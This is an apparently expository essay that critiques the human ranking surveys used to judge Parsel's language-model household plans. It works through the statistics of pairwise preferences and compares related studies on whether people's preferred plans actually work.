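The questionnaire closely followed the one Huang and colleagues had used to collect yes-or-no answers. Participants in the accuracy survey were told to decide whether the steps could complete the task, and that merely restating the task doesn't complete it. They were also told that there was no correct answer and to go by their first intuition. They were then asked to "Rank the following plans based on how accurately they accomplish the task", with 1 for the most accurate and 3 for the least. Participants in the clarity survey were told to "evaluate how easy it is to understand how the provided steps accomplish the task", and ranked the plans from most to least understandable.

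People in both surveys ranked three plans at a time, and the pairwise figures come from those rankings. If someone put the plain Parsel plan first, the baseline second and the indented plan third, that counts as a win for the plain plan over each of the other two and a win for the baseline over the indented plan. A hundred rankings therefore give a hundred comparisons for each pair. Three separate pairwise questions would have allowed $2^3 = 8$ patterns of answers, but a ranking allows only $3! = 6$ because it rules out the two circular ones, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse.

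### What the rankings showed

Participants ranked the plain Parsel plan as more accurate than the baseline in 69% of comparisons, and the indented plan did equally well. Zelikman and colleagues report the clarity results as relative likelihoods instead. Participants were 70% more likely to prefer the plain plan to the baseline than the reverse, and 50% more likely to prefer the indented plan.

The 69% and the 70% look alike but are on different scales. The first is a share of comparisons and the second compares wins with losses. If a plan wins $r$ times as often as it loses, its share of wins is

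$$p = \frac{r}{1+r},$$

so "70% more likely" means $1.7/2.7$, or 63%, and "50% more likely" means 60%. On the scale used for clarity, the accuracy result would be "123% more likely".

| Survey | Plain plan beats baseline | Indented plan beats baseline | Baseline's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69 of 100 | 69 of 100 | 2.38 |
| Clarity | 63 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 2.23 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because a plan's rank is one plus the number of plans ranked above it. If participants had ranked at random, the baseline's average rank would have been 2. Zelikman and colleagues found no notable difference between the two Parsel formats on either question.

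These figures don't determine the full rankings. On accuracy, the baseline came last in between 38 and 69 rankings and first in at most 31. The two 69s also aren't independent evidence, since the same participants compared both Parsel plans with the same baseline plans. Counting pairs is still the fairest way to score such a survey, because Parsel had two entries in every question and a count of first places would have given it two chances to win.

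The abstract of the Parsel paper describes Parsel's plans as more than twice as likely "to be considered accurate" as directly generated ones. This goes further than the survey, in which participants said only which plan was more accurate, not whether any plan was accurate. A plan can be ranked more accurate than another and still be of no use to a robot.

The rankings are also spread thinly over the tasks. The baseline had an executable plan for 86 of the 88 tasks. If each participant's five tasks were a random draw from those 86, the expected number of tasks with at least one ranking in a survey would be

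$$86\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{81}{86}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 60,$$

and about half of those would have only one. So the survey can support an overall preference, with a margin of error that matters at this size, but can't show which kinds of task Parsel is good at.

### Three plans for washing teeth

To illustrate the survey, Zelikman and colleagues print one question from it, for the task "Wash teeth". These are the three plans as they appear in the paper's screenshot, in condensed form:

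| Part of the job | Baseline | Parsel, indented | Parsel, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready | walk to the sink, turn on the tap, grab the toothbrush | find the toothbrush, "plug in sink", pour water into the sink | find and grab the toothbrush, "open toothbrush", grab it again |
| Toothpaste | put it on the toothbrush | pour it into the toothbrush | none |
| Cleaning | wash teeth | scrub teeth with the toothbrush | none |
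| Finishing | rinse the toothbrush, turn off the tap, put the toothbrush in its holder twice, walk to the bedroom | rinse the toothbrush, "plug out sink", drop the toothbrush, wipe teeth with a towel, drop the towel | run to the sink and put the toothbrush on it |
| Length | 20 steps | 12 steps | 10 steps |

The baseline plan is clumsy but would work. The plain Parsel plan never gets to brushing. Most people would probably rank the baseline first, the indented plan second and the plain plan third, although the paper doesn't report how participants ranked this question. This may be one of the roughly three in ten comparisons that Parsel lost.

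All three plans passed the check, which seems inconsistent with the preconditions described earlier. In the indented plan, the character drops a toothbrush and a towel that it never picked up. Raman and colleagues found that using an object without holding it was the most common error in VirtualHome, but this check missed it. A check that recorded which objects can open would also have rejected "open toothbrush". Zelikman and colleagues had to write their own checker, and either its rules were looser than those in other studies or the translation into VirtualHome's syntax dropped or changed some of the lines. The header allows "scrub" with a single object, so "with toothbrush" must have been dropped or changed at some point.

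A person and a simulator can interpret the step "plug in sink" differently. In VirtualHome, "plug in" is an action the character performs on an appliance. But the next step in the plan is to pour water into the sink, and a later one is "plug out sink", so a reader could take the plan to mean putting the plug in the drain, filling the basin and emptying it afterwards, which is a reasonable way to wash. A participant who read it this way would be ranking a better plan than the one the simulator was given.

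Another difficulty is that participants had read in their instructions that restating a task doesn't complete it, and the baseline's central step, "wash teeth", is the name of the task. The step is legitimate because VirtualHome has an action for washing, but a participant who didn't know that could fairly prefer the plan that included scrubbing with a toothbrush.

This question also shows that a ranking doesn't record how much better one plan is than another. The baseline plan works, the indented plan would need repair, and the plain plan omits the task altogether. Ranking the baseline above the indented plan counts as one win, and so does ranking the indented plan above the plain one. Participants could not record a tie or say that none of the plans worked, so a question with three useless plans would have contributed as much to the 69% as a question with three good ones.

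### Was it a fair comparison?

It was sensible to restrict the survey to executable plans. The program had already tested whether the plans ran, so people only had to judge what the program couldn't. The restriction also excluded free-prose plans, which would have had an unfair advantage because readers tend to approve of them even when they can't run. It may have slightly favoured the baseline, because the two tasks for which the baseline had no executable plan couldn't count against it.

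The two methods selected plans for the survey differently, though. Parsel could test many candidates in the simulator, while Huang and colleagues allowed only one plan per task. When their unmodified models wrote several candidates, they picked the one with the highest average log-probability, without running any. Parsel's extra attempts may have raised its accuracy a little, if plans that run also tend to be more complete. They could equally have lowered it, since a search that stops at the first executable plan will accept an evasive one if it runs.

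Zelikman and colleagues don't say how they chose which Parsel plans to show when several had passed. If someone had picked the best-looking ones, the 69% would be much weaker evidence. The "Wash teeth" plans are somewhat reassuring, because nobody selecting for quality would have chosen a plan that leaves out the brushing.

The difference in wording is a more serious worry. The baseline plans consisted of permitted VirtualHome steps, but participants read Parsel's steps in the model's own English, before translation. "Scrub teeth with toothbrush", for example, isn't a VirtualHome step. Phrasing probably explains part of the drop in approval for GPT-3's mapped plans, and it could also explain part of Parsel's lead. Showing participants the translated steps for all three plans would have removed this difference in wording.

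The headings in the indented plans might also have revealed their source. The printed example uses `task_plan` and `wash_teeth`, with underscores as in computer code. The first is the name of Parsel's top-level function, so a participant could see it in one plan per question and start to treat those plans alike. But nobody had told participants what the headings meant, and the plain Parsel plans had no headings and did just as well on accuracy, so the headings can't explain Parsel's lead.

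Even if Parsel's plans were better, the survey doesn't show that splitting tasks into functions made them so. Parsel also differed from the baseline in its prompt, its list of allowed actions and its use of the simulator. For programming problems, Zelikman and colleagues tested the contribution of the Parsel language by having Codex turn the same written solutions directly into Python. Codex solved 6% of 100 problems this way, compared with 25.5% for the full system, which had more attempts at each problem. They report no such test for household plans. The "Wash teeth" example involved hardly any splitting, because the only function below the top one was the task itself.

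### Accuracy and clarity as separate questions

Clarity is worth asking about separately because someone supervising a robot may want to check its plan before it acts, and even an accurate plan is difficult to check if it is hard to follow. A muddled plan can also look less accurate than it is. If Parsel had won on accuracy only because its plans were easier to read, its lead on clarity would probably have been at least as large as its lead on accuracy. It was 6 to 9 points smaller, which is weak evidence that participants were also responding to something else.

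The clarity question doesn't fully separate clarity from accuracy. Participants had to judge how easy it is to see how the steps accomplish the task, which assumes that they do. Every line of the plain "Wash teeth" plan is easy to understand except for "open toothbrush", but a reader can't see how the plan leads to clean teeth. One participant might rank it as clear because it is short and simple, while another might rank it as unclear because it doesn't make sense as a way to do the task, which is a judgment about accuracy.

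The indented plans did no better than the plain ones on clarity, with 60 wins over the baseline against 63. Zelikman and colleagues may have hoped that headings would help, as they do in a recipe with one part for the sauce and one for the pasta, but headings that repeat the name of the task can't help much. Headings might help more with "paint ceiling", which Zelikman and colleagues give as an example of a task with several levels, since the character has to find the painting supplies, find a ladder and use both.

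### Coverage and order

In *Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2022) also had people compare plans with those from Huang and colleagues' method, but allowed ties. They tested a planner called PLAN, which adds facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to the language model's prompt. They sampled 50 VirtualHome tasks and 50 from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair of plans on coverage (whether the steps are complete) and order (whether they are in the right sequence). Workers also rated plans on a five-point scale.

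These are the results for the VirtualHome tasks, with three different language models writing the plans:

| Model and criterion | PLAN better | Tie | Baseline better | PLAN's rating | Baseline's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, coverage | 46.67% | 31.33% | 22.00% | 3.16 | 3.06 |
| BART, order | 50.00% | 22.67% | 27.33% | 3.10 | 2.84 |
| GPT-2, coverage | 42.67% | 22.00% | 35.33% | 3.12 | 3.09 |
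| GPT-2, order | 44.00% | 18.67% | 37.33% | 2.99 | 2.94 |
| GPT-3, coverage | 50.00% | 23.33% | 26.67% | 3.72 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3, order | 53.33% | 23.33% | 23.33% | 3.70 | 3.56 |

Workers rated between 19% and 31% of the pairs as ties. Parsel's participants could not choose a tie, so some of their rankings must have been close to random. Excluding ties, PLAN won 65% of the GPT-3 comparisons on coverage and 70% on order, which is about the size of Parsel's lead. If the ties had split evenly, as they might in a forced choice, the figures would have been 62% and 65%.

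With GPT-3, workers preferred PLAN about twice as often as the baseline, but its average rating was only 0.22 points higher on coverage and 0.14 on order. A small difference in quality can lead most workers to prefer the same method if the difference is fairly consistent. On the WikiHow tasks, the preference on coverage was much stronger (75% to 14%), and the gap in ratings was wider (0.51 points). Parsel's participants gave no ratings, so their two-to-one preference on accuracy could reflect a large improvement or a slight one.

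People can favor one planner when comparing plans and the other when rating them. Lu and colleagues also tested tasks altered by changing the starting point, requiring an extra step or adding a second goal. When GPT-2 wrote the plans for altered VirtualHome tasks, workers preferred PLAN to the baseline on order by 45% to 39%, but rated it slightly lower, at 2.88 against 2.90. Both differences are tiny, so the two planners were most likely about equally good at ordering steps.

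Coverage and order were probably harder to tell apart than accuracy and clarity. Lu and colleagues describe the order question as asking which sequence "covers more steps that are necessary to complete the target task". That wording is about missing steps and doesn't mention their order. If workers saw the same wording, the similar results on the two criteria are to be expected.

People in this study also chose between flawed plans. For "Toast Bread", with GPT-2, the baseline's whole plan was to put bread in the oven, put "food bread" in the oven, and put it on the table, without ever switching the oven on. In PLAN's version, the character puts a slice of bread on the toaster, switches it on, and then looks at the toaster and turns to it. Most people would choose PLAN's version, though it would not get them toast either.

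Automatic scores were a poor substitute for the workers' judgments. Lu and colleagues compared the workers' scores with four measures of similarity between a plan and a human-written reference. The highest correlation they report is 0.323, between the order scores and a measure of how far apart the words of two texts are in meaning. They call this correlation moderate, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the order scores.

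## How much can a ranking of plans establish?

Psychologists have built scales out of comparisons since L. L. Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which assumes an observer who compares things two at a time and may not call them equal. According to *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, researchers have since used the approach on students' writing, cold-brew coffee and spacecraft images. They usually turn the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and sets

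$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

Parsel's plans beat the baseline on accuracy in 69% of comparisons, so their strength is about 2.2 times the baseline's ($0.69/0.31$). On clarity, the ratios are 1.7 for the plain plans and 1.5 for the indented ones. The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody reported. With strengths of 1.7 and 1.5, the plain plan should beat the indented one on clarity 53% of the time, which fits Zelikman and colleagues' remark that the two formats did about equally well. The strengths and intervals here are calculated from their published percentages, because they didn't fit this model and the text of their paper gives no margins of error.

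A strength of 2.2 doesn't mean that Parsel's plans are 2.2 times as accurate. If two plans for washing teeth differed only in whether the toothbrush went back in its holder, and everyone preferred the plan that put it back, the ratio of their strengths would be infinite.

The model also assumes that a method is equally strong on every task. Suppose Parsel won 95% of the time on half of the tasks and 43% on the other half. The average would still be 69%, but it would make sense to use Parsel for some tasks and not for others. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, faced this problem when they compared seven robot controllers at seven universities, where each evaluator chose the task. They added terms for how hard each type of task is and how well each controller suits it. The resulting ranking matched one based on 4,284 robot runs more closely than the standard model's ranking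 did.

### How firm is the 69%?

The three pairwise comparisons in a ranking of three plans are not independent, so 100 rankings should not be counted as 300 separate pieces of evidence. Even if participants ranked at random, the results would be related. The indented plan would have a 1/2 chance of beating the baseline, but that chance would rise to 2/3 if we knew the plain plan had beaten the baseline, because the baseline would then be more likely to have come last.

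*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) gets independent comparisons by splitting each ranking into pairs that have no item in common. A ranking of three plans yields only one such pair. According to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), if researchers extract every pair from partial rankings and treat the pairs as independent, their estimates can stay wrong however much data they collect. Parsel's participants ranked all three plans, so each win rate is a fair estimate on its own, but the two results of 69 out of 100 can't be pooled as 138 wins in 200 independent comparisons.

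For a single pair, such as the plain plan against the baseline, there are 100 comparisons. If they were independent, Wilson's formula would give a 95% interval of

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

where $p$ is the win rate and $n$ the number of comparisons. For 69% this is 59% to 77%, or a strength ratio between about 1.5 and 3.4.

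They weren't independent, though, because 20 people gave five answers each. Someone who likes short plans, or who thinks that "wash teeth" merely restates the task, will probably carry that view through all five questions. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard correction. If the answers in a group of $m$ have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance of their average grows by a factor of

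$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Zelikman and colleagues don't report each participant's answers, so we have to guess $\rho$. A value of 0.2 seems reasonable. It would mean that a participant who favoured Parsel on one question had a 75% chance of favouring it on another, compared with 55% for a participant who had favoured the baseline. With five answers each, the factor is 1.8, and 100 comparisons give about as much information as 56 independent ones.

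| Parsel against the baseline | Win rate | Interval if answers are independent | Interval if ρ = 0.2 | Interval if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, either format | 69% | 59–77% | 56–80% | 52–82% |
| Clarity, plain | 63% | 53–72% | 50–74% | 46–77% |
| Clarity, indented | 60% | 50–69% | 47–72% | 43–75% |

The interval for the lead on accuracy would include 50% only if the correlation reached about 0.69, and people are unlikely to be that consistent across unrelated chores. For the lead on clarity, a correlation of 0.19 would be enough with the plain plans, and almost any correlation would be enough with the indented ones. So participants probably did find Parsel's plans more accurate, but the evidence that they found them clearer is much weaker.

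Parsel's leads in the two surveys differ by 6 to 9 points, but this difference is even weaker evidence. Its standard error is nearly 7 points even if the answers are independent, and about 9 if they have a correlation of 0.2.

Some participants also ranked plans for the same task. If each person's five tasks were drawn at random from the 86 available, each ranking shared its task with about one other, on average. People who see the same plans tend to agree, which widens the intervals further. If the correlation is 0.4 between two people's answers on the same task and 0.2 within each person's answers, the accuracy interval becomes 54% to 81%. None of these intervals accounts for bias, such as participants preferring Parsel's more natural wording.

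Parsel's participants had to choose one plan from each pair, which may have made the lead look smaller than it was. In Lu and colleagues' study, workers could call a tie, and they did so for 23% of the pairs written with GPT-3. If Parsel's participants also couldn't tell the plans apart in 23% of pairs and guessed, a 69% win rate overall would mean a win rate of about 75% in the pairs where they did see a difference.

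### How many rankings would be enough?

Lee gives a simple rule for planning such a survey. If the true win rate is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \delta$, the number of independent comparisons needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a true win rate of 69% takes 73 comparisons, and detecting one of 60% takes 263. If each person gives five answers, and those answers have a correlation of 0.2, the numbers rise to about 131 and 473. If Parsel's indented plans win 60% of the time on clarity, a survey of this size and design would detect it only about a third of the time.

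Lee argues that an inconclusive result often means that the survey was too small, not that the systems are equally good. This applies to Zelikman and colleagues' finding of no notable difference between the plain and indented formats. Even with independent answers, 100 comparisons can reliably detect only a preference of about 66% or more, so a real preference of 60% could easily have gone unnoticed.

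Recruiting more people is better than asking each person more questions. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people answering one question each provide as much evidence as 100 independent comparisons. Twenty people answering 50 questions each give ten times as many answers but only as much evidence as about 93 independent comparisons, and asking them more questions could never raise that above 100.

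### Why the best plan may still fail

A bigger survey would not show whether any of the plans work. In the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying every plan's strength by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, so no strength corresponds to "just good enough". Bockenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, describes this as a problem common to all comparative methods, because judging one item more positively than another doesn't show whether either is attractive.

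Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, put the difference into a small model of how people judge two chatbot answers. It applies equally well to plans. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality a person sees in two plans, and $r$ the lowest quality they would accept. Then

$$\text{A ranks above B if } q_A > q_B, \qquad \text{both fail if } \max(q_A, q_B) < r.$$

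The threshold $r$ appears only in the second condition. Someone who gives only a ranking gives no information about it.

The same win rate can therefore go with very different success rates. Suppose that methods A and B each write a plan for the same 100 tasks, that people always rank a working plan above a failing one, and that A wins 69 times, as Parsel did:

| What the plans are like | A wins | B wins | A's plans that work | B's plans that work |
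|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them work | 69 | 31 | 100 | 100 |
| None of them works | 69 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Both work on 10 tasks, only B's on 31, neither on 59 | 69 | 31 | 10 | 41 |

In the last row, A wins more than twice as often as B but completes about a quarter as many tasks. A wins the ten tasks where both plans work because its plans are tidier, and the 59 where neither works because its failures are less bad. For "Watch TV", A's plan might seat the character in front of a television that is off, while B's sends the character to the kitchen. Most people would rank A's plan higher, although neither plan completes the task.

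Let $a$ be the share of tasks on which only A's plan works and $b$ the share on which only B's works. The difference between their success rates is $a - b$. If people always rank a working plan above a failing one, A wins every task counted in $a$ and loses every task counted in $b$, so $a$ can't exceed 0.69 and $b$ can't exceed 0.31. A's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 31 percentage points below B's to 69 points above it. The range is wider if people sometimes rank a failing plan higher.

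The lower end of that range would need an unusual pair of methods, and a method people find more accurate probably also completes more tasks. But comparisons of the kind that favour B do occur. In the "Wash teeth" question, the baseline's plan would work, while the plain Parsel plan never gets to brushing.

### What rankings do well

Rankings still avoid a serious problem with yes-or-no questions, which is that people have different standards. Raman and colleagues' experimenters, for example, may have marked plans more strictly than Huang and colleagues' annotators. A strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two plans is better. *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* points out that some people tend to agree with whatever they read in a questionnaire, which ranking prevents because they can't put every item first.

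Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that comparisons withstand changing standards. They studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and can vote that both are bad. They used only pairs of models that had stayed the same. From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, or about 14 points in total. Among votes for one answer or the other, the stronger model's share averaged 66.5% and showed no trend. (It had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes.)

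Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Better models had most likely raised everyone's expectations, though the votes can't show whether people wanted more or just noticed more flaws. If someone repeated a 2022 yes-or-no survey of household plans today, the scores could easily be lower.

Comparisons also reveal differences between plans that would get the same score. Atreya and colleagues asked evaluators to give each robot run a progress score from 0 to 100 and to say which of two runs they preferred. Evaluators regularly gave both runs the same score but clearly preferred one, for example because the robot had moved faster or more confidently. This matters more as plans improve, because asking only whether a plan works can't distinguish two methods whose plans all work.

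Raters also seem to agree more when they compare two items than when they grade each separately. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites several studies that found this among people judging the relevance of search results. The advantage may not carry over to language models, since *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that assertive or long-winded answers swayed them more when they compared two answers than when they scored each alone.

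### Adding a zero point

Parsel's accuracy survey would have lost most of its ambiguity if each participant, after ranking the three plans, had also answered "How many of these plans would complete the task?" Because the plans are ranked by accuracy, an answer of 1 would mean that the participant thought only the top plan would work. The answer would give a yes or no for each plan and so distinguish the three rows of the table above.

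Chen and colleagues recommend always asking for a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability. Adding "none of them works" as an option in the ranking question saves a step, but it discards information about which failure was closer to working. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgments of language model answers, avoids meaningless wins this way by letting annotators choose "neither response is valid" when both are so bad that there is no point in naming a winner. On Chatbot Arena, "both are bad" votes increasingly replaced votes for a winner, so rising standards also changed which comparisons counted.

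A yes-or-no question brings back the problem of differing standards. Researchers can avoid relying on one by including a plan of known quality in every ranking. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* describes both approaches in psychology, where researchers find the zero point either by also asking for direct ratings or by including a neutral item in the comparisons.

For household plans, the added item could be one that barely does the task. Give this plan a strength of 1, and suppose again that method A has 2.2 times the strength of method B:

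| | Strengths of A and B | A beats the added plan | B beats the added plan | A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most plans work | 4.4 and 2 | 81% | 67% | 69% |
| Most plans fail | 0.22 and 0.1 | 18% | 9% | 69% |

The last column is the same in both rows, but the two before it differ greatly. If the added plan is only just adequate and people judge correctly, any plan that beats it works, so those two columns also estimate the success rates.

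Researchers would have to write and check such a plan for each task. The human-written VirtualHome programs are an obvious source, but Huang and colleagues' annotators approved of them only about 70% of the time, so researchers would first need to remove the bad ones. They could also make a second, failing plan by deleting an essential step, such as switching on the television. If participants ranked that plan above the complete one, they either weren't reading carefully or didn't think the step mattered.

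Fixed items also help researchers compare surveys from different years. Chen and colleagues used votes on other pairs of unchanged models to estimate how much harsher people had become each month, then subtracted that from each model's results. For 18 frequently judged models, this adjustment reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. They suggest that fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference, because even an unchanged model keeps getting new prompts. A household task with a saved plan is such a pair, and researchers could reuse it for as long as the task remained familiar to people.

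## Do the plans people prefer work better when carried out?

The participants who ranked Parsel's plans only read them, so their rankings can't show whether the plans they put first would have worked better when carried out. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested this with another kind of plan, written to help people answer maths and trivia questions. They asked people which of two plans would help them more, and then had them follow one. The plan that most people preferred was more helpful in 52.0% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, where choosing at random would give 50%.

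### Choosing one plan and following another

The study ran on a website called Planorama, where 126 people from university courses and online forums worked on 300 questions. Half were school maths problems, and half were trivia questions that take several facts to answer, such as how many stars are on the flag of the country where a singer's spouse is a citizen. For each question, a language model wrote two plans, usually of about three steps. It was told to vary the strategy, the level of detail or the number of steps, and never to give away the answer. Balepur and colleagues checked the plans by hand.

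Participants saw the question with both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called a tie. The website then gave them one of the two at random, whatever they had picked. It revealed the steps one at a time, provided a calculator for maths and a Wikipedia search for trivia, and allowed three minutes. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions, seven to nine per plan. A third of the participants skipped the comparison and did about as well on the questions as the rest, so comparing the plans first doesn't seem to have changed how people used them.

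Random assignment gives each plan both to people who wanted it and to people who didn't, so their skill is less likely to be mistaken for the plan's effect. If everyone followed the plan they chose and good mathematicians liked short plans, short plans would look helpful just because better mathematicians used them.

Luck could still affect the results. Each person could try only one of the two plans for a question, because they would know the answer the second time. With so few people per plan, one plan could easily get the stronger users.

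### One score for accuracy and speed

To correct for differences in skill, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able people are and how hard the test items are at the same time. Here an item $i$ is a question together with one of its plans. It has a difficulty $\beta_i$ and a discrimination $\gamma_i$, which sets how sharply the result depends on skill. If person $j$ has skill $\theta_j$, the chance that they answer correctly on the first try is

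$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

When they do answer correctly, the model predicts the time $t_{ij}$ they took:

$$\log t_{ij} = \mu + \gamma_i(\beta_i - \theta_j) + \text{noise}.$$

The two equations rescale $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ differently but share the same underlying difficulty, so an item counts as easy if people solve it accurately and fast. The model excludes time spent on wrong answers, since a long failed attempt could mean either confusion or persistence.

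For example, if $\gamma_i$ is 1, a person with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly at a difficulty of 0 and a 50% chance at a difficulty of 1. A correct answer from a weak participant lowers the estimated difficulty more than one from a strong participant does. Two items with the same question differ only in the plan, so the plan with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful. Balepur and colleagues also reached the same conclusion about preferences using plain averages of accuracy and time.

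### Little better than chance

Across all 300 pairs, the published figures work out to 152 in which most people preferred the more helpful plan, 129 in which they preferred the less helpful one, and 19 ties. The researchers also had GPT-4o follow every plan with similar tools, and scored its results in the same way. The intervals in this table assume 150 independent pairs for each type of question:

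| What predicts the more helpful plan | Maths | 95% interval | Trivia | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people's preference | 52.0% | 44–60% | 55.7% | 48–63% |
| GPT-4o's own results with the two plans | 57.3% | 49–65% | 62.7% | 55–70% |

Both intervals for people's preferences include 50%. With all 300 pairs together, the rate is 53.8%, with an interval of 48% to 59%. (Language models that judged the same pairs without following the plans never exceeded 60% either.)

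People may have been somewhat better judges than this suggests, because the helpfulness score is itself uncertain. Suppose that 80% of people would answer correctly with one plan and 60% with the other. If eight people use each, the worse plan will match or beat the better one on accuracy more than a quarter of the time. Let $c$ be the chance that the score identifies the truly better plan, and $a$ the chance that people's preference does. If their errors are independent, the two agree with probability

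$$ac + (1-a)(1-c).$$

With $c$ at 0.75, agreement of 53.8% means that people picked the better plan about 58% of the time. Even at the top of the interval, they would have picked it just under 70% of the time. The score can't be pure noise, because GPT-4o's results on the trivia questions agreed with it more often than chance would explain.

It is less clear how much the two plans in a pair really differed. Balepur and colleagues labeled the plans in each pair better and worse by their results, and took the clear gap between the two groups as evidence that some plans help more than others. But sorting by results produces a gap even when there is no real difference. If both plans had a true accuracy of 70% and eight people used each, the higher-scoring plan would lead by about 18 percentage points on average, purely by chance.

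The most direct test compares how people did with their favourite plan and with the one they had passed over, without relying on the helpfulness score. Each participant named a favourite before being given a plan at random. Accuracy and speed were about the same with either plan. This counts against the idea that each person knows what suits them and that these differences cancel out in a majority vote. The result could mean that people can't tell which plan will help them, or that the plans in most pairs were about equally helpful. In either case, giving people the plan they preferred would barely have improved their results.

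### What people went by

Participants preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. Balepur and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how a result changes with each feature of a plan, and found that an extra step lowered a plan's vote share relative to its rival by roughly 12 points in maths and 8 in trivia. In maths, people also favoured plans that repeated words, perhaps because "find x, find y" looks orderly, and in trivia they favoured plans that reused words from the question.

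These features explain only 12% to 14% of the variation in preferences, but they explain even less of the variation in helpfulness: none in maths and 5% in trivia. Some of that difference must come from noise in the helpfulness score, which no feature can predict. The preference for brevity wasn't always a mistake, since shorter trivia plans did help people more.

The researchers read all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. One trivia question asked for the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan told people to look for his "major films", and a similar plan told them to look for his "biggest box office hit". Most people preferred the box office plan. Five of those who followed it searched for that phrase and landed on the page for *John Carter*, which didn't help. Accuracy was 67% with the box office plan and 100% with the other. This would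 have been hard to foresee from the text of the plans, because the problem came from how a search engine handled the words.

In another problem, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making four free throws and five two-point baskets in each game, and the question is how many three-pointers she averages per game. The popular plan subtracts the season's 60 points from free throws and 150 from two-pointers, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, and then divides by 15 games. The other plan starts by dividing 345 by 15 to get 23 points a game, then subtracts the 14 from free throws and two-pointers, which leaves 9 points, or three three-pointers. Both plans give the correct answer, but only 30% of people who used the popular plan reached it, compared with everyone who used the other. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people trusted the more familiar method. The unpopular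 plan also keeps the numbers small, an advantage that is easier to see once you start calculating.

### Valid steps, carried out badly

Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts, by people and by GPT-4o, to follow the 25 least helpful plans. Most failed at a valid step that the person or model carried out wrongly. In one attempt, the plan said to multiply the number of letters in Jessica's name by the price per bracelet, and the participant counted six letters instead of seven.

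The sorting involved some judgement. The researchers blame one participant for answering 81.78 instead of rounding to 82. The 81.78 appears to come from a question about the average percentage of popcorn kernels that pop in three bags. The three percentages average exactly 82, but one of the plans has people pool the kernels from all the bags, which gives 184 out of 225, or 81.78%. If that is how the participant got 81.78, the plan had them calculate the wrong quantity, and rounding would only have hidden the error.

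Even with a few such cases moved, the finding is a problem for clarity as a criterion. The step about Jessica's name went wrong even though someone asked how easily they can see what it contributes would give it full marks. So Parsel's small lead on clarity, even if it is real, wouldn't show that its plans are easier to carry out. To find out whether a plan is easy to follow, researchers need to watch people follow it. Planorama did some of this by inviting people to type an answer after each step, which shows where they went wrong.

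### Does this apply to household plans?

The 52% and 55.7% are not estimates of how often Parsel's participants were right, because those participants were comparing plans with much larger visible flaws. One of the "Wash teeth" plans never gets to brushing, which a careful reader can notice without carrying out the plan. Most of Planorama's plans led to the right answer, so its participants had to detect finer differences.

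They also had a harder question to answer than Parsel's participants did, because predicting which plan will help you requires knowing your own weaknesses and how the search tool behaves. Parsel's participants judged how accurately a plan's steps would accomplish a familiar chore, which mostly requires knowing how the chore is done.

A maths problem has one right answer, so Planorama could score success without asking anyone's opinion. For a task such as "Decorate it", success depends partly on whether the owner likes the result, so what people prefer can't differ as much from what succeeds as it did in Planorama.

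On the other hand, the choice of plan matters more for a robot than for a person, because a person can repair a weak plan while following it, whereas a robot fails if a step is missing. Yet readers who fill in missing steps themselves may overlook the omissions that would stop a robot. The executability check should have kept many such omissions out of Parsel's survey, though the check was lenient.

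Planorama therefore gives good reason to distrust a narrow preference between two competent plans, but less reason to doubt that people can spot a plan that leaves out the main part of the job.

### Polished but wrong

Readers can also miss plain errors when the text sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. The tasks included how-to questions from WikiHow, news summaries and product descriptions. Crowd workers marked errors in the results, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The workers missed factual errors generally, and missed more in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary outputs, though the researchers found fewer in it.

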